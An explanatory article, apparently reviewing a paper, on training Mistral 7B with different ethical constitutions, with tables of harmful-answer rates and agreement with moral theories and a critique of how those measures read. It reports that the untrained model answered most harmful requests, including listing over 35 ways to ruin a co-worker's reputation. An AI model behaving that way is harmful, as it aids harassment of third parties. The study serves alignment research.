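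The researchers started with Mistral 7B, an open model from 2023, and first trained it to be helpful without teaching it to refuse anything. When asked how to ruin a co-worker's reputation, it listed more than 35 methods. A much larger model, Hermes 3, then used a constitution to criticise and rewrite this answer over three rounds. The researchers trained the small model on the original question paired with the final answer.

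The small model therefore never received the constitution itself. It encountered double effect only through any traces Article V left in the rewritten answers. In the published example, all four constitutions led to a refusal, but for different reasons. The deontological answer was based on the co-worker's dignity and the wrong of using people merely as means. The consequentialist answer was based on the pain to the co-worker and the loss of trust in the team.

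For each constitution, the researchers trained a broad model on many kinds of harmful request and two narrow models, one on harassment and one on illegal acts. Each trained model learned from 1,000 examples, half of them ordinary helpful answers and half answers to harmful requests. The researchers tested all 12 models on 240 harmful requests, collecting five answers to each.

They also showed the models statements typical of different moral theories and asked whether each was something the model would say. Claude Sonnet 4 judged both the answers to the harmful requests and the responses to the statements. Some statements opposed a theory, so rejecting them counted as agreeing with it.

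| Model | Harmful answers | Agreement with deontology | Agreement with utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training with a constitution | 92.1% | 63% | 61% |
| Deontological, broad | 6.3% | 63% | 16% |
| Deontological, harassment only | 22.8% | 96% | 35% |
| Deontological, illegal acts only | 10.2% | 94% | 60% |
| Consequentialist, broad | 7.8% | 13% | 82% |
| Consequentialist, harassment only | 18.5% | 32% | 84% |
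| Consequentialist, illegal acts only | 13.3% | 56% | 75% |

### What spread beyond the training examples

The narrow models also refused more requests of kinds they had not been trained on. The deontological model trained on illegal acts gave harmful answers to 15.2% of requests for misinformation, down from 90.7% before training. For the model trained on harassment, the rate for chemical and biological requests fell from 97.6% to 36.7%. The paper calls this effect "emergent alignment".

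Every constitution produced the effect, including the subordinate one, so the effect is not evidence that the models apply deontology. All four theories support refusing to help with harassment or malware. These requests don't test double effect either, because the harm is usually what the user wants, and there is no competing good that might justify it as a side effect.

The responses to the statements are better evidence that the theories themselves made a difference. Training on deontological answers about harassment raised agreement with deontology from 63% to 96%, although the training examples included no questions about moral theories. Training on consequentialist answers had the opposite effect.

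The broad deontological model is a puzzling exception because it was given the widest range of examples but agreed with deontology no more often than before. It replaced some of its explicit disagreement, which fell from 26% to 12%, with ambiguous responses, which rose from 11% to 25%. The clearest change was a drop of 45 percentage points in its agreement with utilitarianism.

The paper summarises such changes in a measure called "constitutional voice". It takes the change in agreement with the model's own theory and subtracts the average change for the other three categories in the test, which are utilitarianism, virtue ethics and deference to authority. For the broad deontological model, the result is

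0 − (−45 − 13 − 3.3) / 3 = 20.4

The result is positive only because the model agreed less with everything else, not because it came to accept deontology more.

A model can also agree with a theory without applying it consistently. The deontological model trained on illegal acts agreed with deontology 94% of the time but still agreed with utilitarianism 60% of the time, almost as often as before. A deontologist may accept some utilitarian statements, but a consistently deontological model should have rejected many of them. A developer who looked only at the 94% figure would overestimate how consistently the model applied deontology.

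Several of the deontological statements don't fit double effect. One is that there is a duty to follow moral rules "without consideration for what the consequences may be". Someone who follows double effect has to weigh the good against the harm, so they would reject this statement, and the test would count that as disagreement with deontology. A score of 100% could therefore indicate agreement with a stricter and simpler theory than the one in Article V.

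The trained models picked up some of the constitution's language. The deontological model trained on rewritten answers about harassment applied an idea from them to a different kind of question. When the researchers asked whether it should try to maximise happiness, it answered that "we cannot intentionally harm or use others merely as means to this end". But a model could repeat that sentence in both versions of the mine case, even though reversing the fan does not use the miner as a means. The study's tests do not show whether the model can tell the two versions apart.

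The results give no clear reason to prefer the deontological constitution for safety. The virtue-based model gave the fewest harmful answers among the broad models, and the consequentialist model gave the fewest among those trained only on harassment. But of the models trained on illegal acts, the deontological one gave harmful answers in 15.2% of cases when tested on misinformation, compared with 24.4% for the consequentialist one. The paper concludes that developers should test how well a theory carries over to unfamiliar cases, as well as how safe the model is on cases like those in its training.

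The paper also warns against combining the best examples from different constitutions. If a developer used the virtue-based answers about cybercrime and the deontological answers about misinformation, each set might do best in its own category, but it would be hard to predict which theory the model would follow for questions about bullying. A developer who wanted one model to respect both double effect and the universal law test would face a similar uncertainty when the two principles disagree.

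Mistral 7B is small and old, so larger models might learn more from the same articles. Testing whether they learn the distinction between means and side effects would not be a large project. The researchers have published their training code and estimate that a single graphics processor can rebuild all their models in a few hours. Most of the work would be writing a few hundred new pairs like the mine case.
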